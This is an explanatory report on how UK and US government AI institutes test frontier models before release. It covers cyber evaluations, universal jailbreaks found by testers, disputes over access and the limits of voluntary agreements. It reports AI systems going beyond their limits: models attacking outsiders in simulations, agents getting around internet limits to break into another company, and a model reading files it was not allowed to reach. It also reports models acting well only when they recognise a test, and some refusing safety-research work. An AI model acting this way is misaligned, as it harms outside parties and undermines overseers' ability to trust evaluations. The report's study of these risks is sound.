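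UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed its test design, and it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Tests of 2026 models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived during that pause. Before its release, UK AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders as Mythos 5 had done, but this time its actions could not affect the real world. The testers used Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the environment another model works in, including the responses to its commands. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two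 earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) put the rate at 29.2% of the simulations.

Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models across 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, a model received a hacking challenge with a defined target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the models' notes to see why a model held back.

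| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its notes for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
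| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but their notes suggest different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly found no workable way to attack. A more skilled model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well have attacked. Testers who could see only the models' actions would have missed this difference.

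UK AISI has also made its tests of hacking skill much harder. Designers of practice networks usually plant a way in for the model to find. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without a planted route and put its design through a security review. It then tested three OpenAI models on the network with their safeguards disabled, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra found a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

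Two years earlier, o1 had failed 22 of 40 competition puzzles with ten attempts at each. Even so, the Zero Energy result does not show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version also has safeguards. UK AISI published the results on 1 December, after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale.

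### Too little time

A short test is better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a network once has the skill, but one that fails may have been given a bad prompt or the wrong tools, and the testers may not have had time to find out. The institutes expected users of o1 to discover techniques that their testers had missed.

Testers can run a hundred copies of a model at once, but more computers help only up to a point, because people still have to find the faults in the set-up and work out what the results mean. Reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, give an idea of how long this takes. One METR employee spent three weeks reviewing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to Charnock and colleagues. Later, METR and another research group had six days at OpenAI to investigate a break-in by the company's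 agents. There was so much material that they had AI agents do a substantial part of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable.

### A model that changes after the test

Developers often keep working on a model until its release and update it afterwards. US AISI and UK AISI limited their claims about o1 to the version they had tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

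Versions of a model can behave very differently. In UK AISI's simulations, the rate of attempted attacks on outsiders fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Testers who saw only one version would have had little idea how the other behaved. A later version can also behave worse, and no published agreement requires a developer to give testers the exact version it will release.

### Models that recognise a test

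Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% was a real improvement. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to identify a situation as a possible alignment test, and a model that does so may behave well only because it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in just 2% of its runs.

A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may look worse than it is, because it may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the replies to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% score might therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, partly because Mythos 5 had given the same excuse when its target was real.

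This was already a general problem before the July incident. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

UK AISI met a related difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in tests that included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though some models frequently refused to do the work. AISI cautioned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

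The July incident makes the problem harder to solve. Tests on the open internet are realistic but can hurt people. Simulations avoid that risk, but a capable model can recognise them more easily. UK AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra from its replay of the incident for this reason, and is trying to make its simulations more convincing.

### Use inside the company

By the time outsiders test a model, the company may already have used it to write code or help train its successor. Testers who access the model through an interface cannot see what the company allows it to do internally or whether anyone monitors it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

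The break-in that METR investigated is an example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with much the same access as employees. The evaluators could examine the permissions that a company gives its agents and check whether its alarms work. To address developers' worries about trade secrets and embarrassing discoveries, the researchers suggest supervising the evaluators and limiting what they can take away. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. Private groups, METR and its partner Redwood Research, carried out the first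 two, rather than CAISI or UK AISI.

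## Have the tests changed a model or a release?

Developers have fixed flaws and strengthened safeguards after government testers pointed out weaknesses. No public case shows that a finding by CAISI or UK AISI stopped or delayed a release under these agreements. The closest case is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, but the company said it based that decision on its own tests.

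Much of the evidence comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes, including examples of what the testers found and what the company did about it.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can operate a computer on a user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

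CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't use the flaws, because OpenAI's other protections would stop them. After more work, it combined the flaws with another weakness in an attack that succeeded about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

The flaws were serious, and OpenAI's own checks before launch had evidently missed them, which is good evidence that a government team can find things a developer doesn't. But the team found them after the launch, so the finding could not have affected the release.

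### Stronger safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI started earlier, in May 2025, with tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and for GPT-5, which came out in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

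OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, it repaired software, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained its classifiers. According to the company, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would probably have set off enough warnings for OpenAI to ban them before they finished.

It is harder to tell how dangerous the original weaknesses were. The testers had inside information, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find some of the weaknesses. The work continued through both launches, but OpenAI did not tie it to either one, and nothing in its account suggests that a launch had to wait for the institute's approval.

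Others besides UK AISI also tested these safeguards. Sixteen researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of biological safeguard testing in all. UK AISI contributed to the improvement, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that protect its models. The institutes tested them before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and kept testing afterwards. In most of the examples in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched a weakness or improved its detection of disguised requests. When government testers discovered a universal jailbreak, Anthropic went further and decided to redesign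 its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack.

Anthropic did not disclose how long the redesign took or how many weaknesses the institutes found. It was still working on a fix for the most recent weakness when it published its account. The institutes also commented on the evidence behind Anthropic's safety claims and on its plans for monitoring models after release. Such advice could influence a release decision more than a report of a single flaw, but the company gave no example of a decision that changed.

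Neither government has added much detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the work had led to "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also relied on the two posts for its account of the findings. The evidence therefore comes mostly from two posts in which companies describe their own conduct, though the government endorsements make it unlikely that the companies invented or badly distorted the findings.

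British officials have given broader totals. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. In March 2026 a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that developers had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His answer matters because it concerns fixes made before launch, unlike the ChatGPT Agent case. But he did not describe any of the vulnerabilities, and a count does not distinguish a trivial gap in a filter from a route to a weapon.

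Safeguards have improved over the same period, at least in some models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some types of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Developers also had their own reasons to improve safeguards, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the institutes.

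### Warnings about models that went on sale

When testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every harmful request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

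GPT-5.5 was on general sale by the middle of May. The institute's finding had led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards, but the institute had no power to delay the release until it had tested the changes. The changes may have worked well, but the public has only OpenAI's word for it, and independent testing is supposed to provide better evidence.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that simulates attacks, told The New York Times in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) what companies usually do after his team shares a problem with them: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." The developer chooses the fix and decides when it is good enough.

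AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations, a problem that a better filter would have done less to fix. OpenAI released it, and there is no public sign that the finding changed the model or its launch date.

These two cases are more informative than the tests of 2024. The institutes found OpenAI's o1 no more dangerous in most respects than models already on sale. Two people told TIME that a pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks (*Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025). Neither result gave the developer much reason to hold its model back. By 2026 the testers were reporting abilities and behaviour that might justify a delay, but the models still went on sale.

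### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

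Anthropic offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

Government testers had access to the model before it was announced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company gave it to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. Anthropic told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had also briefed senior US officials before the launch, including some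 at the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials can learn what a company has found from a briefing without testing the model themselves.

Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has published when the institute received Claude Mythos Preview. The system card includes results from an unnamed outside group that had an early version, and these resemble those in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In both, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, but it failed on a simulated industrial control system. However, the unnamed group estimated that an expert would need more than 10 hours to complete the network attack, while UK AISI estimated 20. The group could be UK AISI using an earlier estimate or a different network, or it could be someone else.

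Even if the outside group was UK AISI, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's own findings drove the decision to restrict access. The company wrote that "in our testing" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that it had restricted access "based on these findings". The outside group's results were less alarming. Its simulated networks had known kinds of weakness and no active defenders, and the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment. Those results support concern about the model, but they don't include the finding Anthropic gave as its reason.

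The timing also supports this. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, and many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Government testers may have confirmed Anthropic's view or made it more confident, and they may also have given private or classified advice. But nothing published shows that they proposed the restriction or that Anthropic would have released the model without their input.

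Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, had not required the restriction. The decision was a judgement of the kind developers had made before any government institute existed. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the case to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld from the public because the company was unsure how people would use it.

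UK AISI published its evaluation six days after Anthropic's announcement. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, but did not recommend whether Anthropic should release the model. Anthropic had already restricted the model by then, so the findings mainly served to warn possible victims.

UK AISI found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview at finding security vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*), yet OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. If the institute's findings had determined who could use each model, the two releases should have been similar. OpenAI also relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, whereas Anthropic did not block its partners' requests because it wanted them to use the model's full abilities for defence, but in each case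 the developer decided how much risk to accept.

Anthropic soon eased the restriction. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations and said that models of the same class would reach all customers within weeks (9to5Mac, 2026). A public model derived from Mythos was available by 12 June. That day, the US government restricted access to both models through export controls, not a testing agreement (Rinehart, 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*).

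The table sorts the public cases by their effect.

| Effect | Clearest public case | Did a government finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed | OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Safeguard strengthened | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after a universal jailbreak | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Release narrowed | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic cites its own tests |
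| Release delayed | The public waited about two months for a model derived from Mythos | No public evidence that it did |
| Release stopped | None under these agreements | – |

### Influence that outsiders cannot see

Developers choose which of these cases to publicize, and they have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed quickly than a warning they rejected. The institutes could fill the gap, but TIME reported that UK AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. Published cases therefore can't show how often developers follow the advice they receive, since the total number of recommendations is unknown.

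An institute could persuade a developer to delay a release without the public finding out. Developers seldom announce release dates far in advance, so nobody outside would notice a two-week wait. The company might not want to admit that its model had been unready, and the institute would probably keep quiet to protect the relationship. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence against short delays, but it is reasonable evidence that the institutes have not blocked a major model for long, because customers and journalists would have noticed the absence.

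A test can also have an effect before it starts, because a developer that expects government specialists may look harder for weaknesses. The testers would then find less, and their influence would look smaller than it was. This probably happens to some extent, but the developer would fix many of the same flaws anyway, because it also prepares for hackers, customers and its own outside testers.

These causes are hard to separate in Anthropic's recent models. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations, and the institute's July incident might explain why Anthropic changed the training. But two days after the institute discovered that incident, Anthropic reported three of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Either discovery would have been enough reason to change the training.

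Better records would partly settle whether the tests have changed a model or a release. US crash investigators publish their recommendations and track what happens to each one. The AI institutes could do something similar without explaining how to defeat a safeguard, by publishing the number of serious findings, the date the developer received each one, and whether the developer had fixed the problem by the time of release. Developers might share less if they expected to appear in such a list, so the institutes would have to weigh public evidence against access, and at present they mostly choose access.

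### Is advice a form of power?

There is a good argument that an institute doesn't need a legal veto, because ignoring its advice is too risky for the developer. Once the institute has documented a danger, the developer can no longer claim it didn't know. If it releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, journalists, legislators and injured people's lawyers will ask who knew about the danger and when. A careful executive will want to be able to answer that the company fixed the problem. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's extensive redesign are what one would expect if developers took the advice seriously.

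But this pressure is weaker if the warning stays private. The institutes have usually published after the release, as they did with o1 and GPT-6 Astra, which is too late for public embarrassment to influence it. A developer might still fear that a private warning would come out later in court or through a leak, but that threat is more distant than a critical report on launch day.

The opposing view is that advice without the power to hold a release amounts to help with quality control. CAISI and OpenAI both wanted ChatGPT Agent to be secure. CAISI supplied skilled testers, OpenAI got a better product, and the repair took a day. OpenAI listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits of the collaboration. A company would normally pay for such a service. A company that accepts this help at little expense might still reject advice that would mean giving up a month of sales.

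Quality control can still be valuable. If a safeguard is all that separates a malicious user from usable help with a pathogen, repairing it may matter more than delaying the model by a week. The institutes also have knowledge of weapons that few companies have, but they don't make decisions that bind the developers. AISI describes its access to the companies as a way to "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves those decisions with the developers.

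*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised UK AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company assessments of a model's safety differ. It listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

No such disagreement has become public. Neither institute publicly asked a developer to hold back a model in any of the cases above, so there is no example of a developer obeying or refusing. The public cases show that advice works well when a fix is quick and both sides want it. We still don't know whether it would work against a developer's commercial interest, and a developer that had just spent heavily on a model would have strong reasons to trust its own assessment over the institute's.

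## What happens when a developer gives access late, or not at all?

So far, developers that gave access late or not at all have faced awkward questions from journalists and legislators but no formal penalty. This has happened to the UK at least three times, with several developers in early 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In the first two cases, the developers had made loose promises and kept to their own timetables. In the third, the US government had reportedly asked developers to delay giving the UK access.

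### The British institute's first months

According to The New York Times, the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. But in April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their newest models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

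Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to do.

Clark had a point, because nobody had yet settled how long a test should take or how to protect an unreleased model. Both institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, so these problems were solvable. Clegg's objection to duplicate testing would apply even if testing were easy, but few governments could test a frontier model in 2024, so the burden was still mostly hypothetical. Meta also did not sign with the American institute in August, when Anthropic and OpenAI did, which suggests that duplication was not its only concern.

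It is hard to say that any of these companies broke a promise, because the Bletchley text gave governments a role in seeing that testing happened but did not name a model, a date or a tester. A company could support that wording and still release its next model without contacting the UK government.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Governments tried to get something firmer at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments, and to explain publicly whether and how governments took part.

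Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google confirmed to TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

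Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI. It did not say when the checks took place, so its answer does not contradict the complaint. Whether the British test was late depends on what counts as deployment. It came too late if an experimental version counts, but could have been in time if deployment means the finished version, which Google released in June 2025.

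The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. That definition is better for safety, because someone planning a cyber-attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But the Seoul text did not require the British government to test models, so their strongest complaint was about openness. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but the public learned the order of events five months later from a journalist.

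Google paid no penalty, and it could repeat the Gemini 2.5 Pro timetable today without breaching the memorandum it signed that December.

### Meta and xAI

For most of this period, neither Meta nor xAI had a known testing agreement to breach. The lack of an agreement matters most when Meta publishes a model's weights, as it did with Llama 3 in April 2024, because Meta can't use later findings to fix copies that people have already downloaded.

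xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which drew criticism from researchers at rival developers, and published one some weeks later. At launch the public had no way of telling from xAI's documents whether any government had tested the model. xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026. By then, as Axios noted, the White House had moved sharply away from its policy of putting rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

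### Scoring voluntary promises

Outsiders can't fairly score compliance with the testing agreements while most of the terms are secret. The nearest substitute is a study of earlier public promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against each one. Some indicators relate closely to the testing agreements, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it shares information with governments.

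A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

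These figures reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence, and a company that protects its weights well has sensible reasons not to describe how. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. The scores therefore don't show how often developers keep their word, only that, for nearly half of what the companies promised, the public could not tell whether they had done it.

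Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, companies in very different businesses made the same promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. They recommend precise commitments that the public can verify, for instance through a progress report after six months. A testing agreement could do this with just a notice period in days and a published date on which testers received each model. Publishing that date for Gemini would have settled the factual side of the dispute in March instead of August.

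### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which described Mythos 5.1 as available only to "a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

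About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch, though it had given access to comparable American bodies. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

The FT called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is too strong, given the 2024 reports and Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it does seem to be the first known gap since Anthropic began giving the institute regular access. Anthropic reported UK AISI's hacking tests in its Claude Opus 5 system card as recently as 24 July.

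Mythos 5.1 was an important model to test. Anthropic found that it had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Because of the summer's incidents, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It found weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor than its predecessors. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated this behaviour low in severity.

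Independent testing before release would have been useful for the behaviour that caused the July incident. Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). When UK AISI later ran its own scenarios, its figures for attempted attacks on outsiders were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither result disproves the other. Both found an improvement, but a customer would get a very different idea of the remaining risk from each.

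Anthropic did not explain its decision, and the July incident is one possible reason. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests, and UK AISI had paused its own riskiest ones. But UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release on 3 September, so it could presumably have tested Mythos 5.1 the same way.

A restriction on foreign access fits the facts better. The Next Web reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1 either. As Ticong points out, though, such a restriction does not explain why UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected US organisations after a government review.

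### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

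When asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged on the record that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

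There is a reasonable case for giving the US a head start. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and giving it to more organisations raises the risk of a leak. The US government also has to protect its own systems. But UK AISI had been handling unreleased American models for about two years, and its findings could help protect American networks too.

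A request to wait is weaker than a ban but can have the same effect. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch. If American testers go first and need 25 days, British testers have five. If the Americans need all 30, the British get no time before launch unless the developer postpones it, which no agreement requires. The British test of GPT-6 Astra is therefore consistent with a US-first policy if the American review ended early enough.

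It isn't clear which models the request covered or when the White House made it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. All three models had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so anyone could already use them. UK AISI therefore stood to lose only the special access that developers give testers, such as versions without filters.

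The claims in this episode rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | Financial Times report; de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make UK AISI wait | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
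| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed; Anthropic has not explained |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph |
| UK AISI tested Mythos 5.1 later | UK AISI's published results |

### The reversal, and whether access resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters relayed the report but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations on 22 September, but there is no public evidence that Burnham raised the matter or that the meeting changed anything.

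Later test results are better evidence of access than the Telegraph's story. UK AISI's study of attacks on outsiders, published on 23 October, included both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The institute therefore had access to Mythos 5.1 within about seven weeks of its launch, and perhaps much sooner, so the developer gave access to that model late rather than refusing it permanently.

OpenAI also kept cooperating. On 1 December AISI published its tests of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that has the safeguards against hacking disabled and isn't available to ordinary customers. AISI clearly has access to models for testing again, but it's unclear whether it gets them before release, because neither publication gives the date it received them.

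### Why developers usually cooperate

Developers had several reasons to give access before anyone could require it. The most direct is free expert testing. The institute's stated purpose, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, includes helping developers "strengthen the security of their systems". Developers also benefit from the specialists' classified knowledge of threats.

Giving access also helps a developer's reputation, because it can tell customers that a government has examined its model, whereas a refusal makes news. Governments are also large customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a company that wants more of that work has reason to stay on good terms with the US government. Companies that cooperate can also argue that a law requiring them to do so is unnecessary.

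In early 2024 most of these motives were weak. The British institute was a few months old and had no published record of finding flaws that developers had missed, and Sunak's government was in no hurry to legislate. A company that declined to give access risked a critical article, which is roughly what happened.

By the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the testing was more valuable, but Google could still get it after the release. Reputation was the motive that failed, because it worked too slowly. The letter arrived five months after the launch, when customers had already judged the model by using it. Google also had strong competitors in the spring of 2025, and waiting for a test would have put it at an immediate disadvantage. Meta's long holdout suggests that the other motives can be weak too, even for a company that wants good relations with the US government. A developer that plans to publish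 its weights may expect less benefit from a test of safeguards that users can remove.

Anthropic's case in 2026 is different, because the company had about as much reason as ever to work with UK AISI. The institute had found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards and had just discovered dangerous behaviour in its previous model. If Anthropic held back at the White House's request, it still had those reasons to cooperate but had a stronger one to please the US government.

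In June the US government had used export controls to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, and by July it was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A request from Washington therefore carried an implied threat, unlike one from London. Anthropic could get much of what the British offered from CAISI, which provides testing and classified expertise too. The damage to Anthropic's reputation was also limited, because many readers would blame the White House.

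Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web reports that he wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Access returned within weeks, which counts against the strongest version of this view, but the White House made its request informally and could do so again.

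### What Britain could do about it

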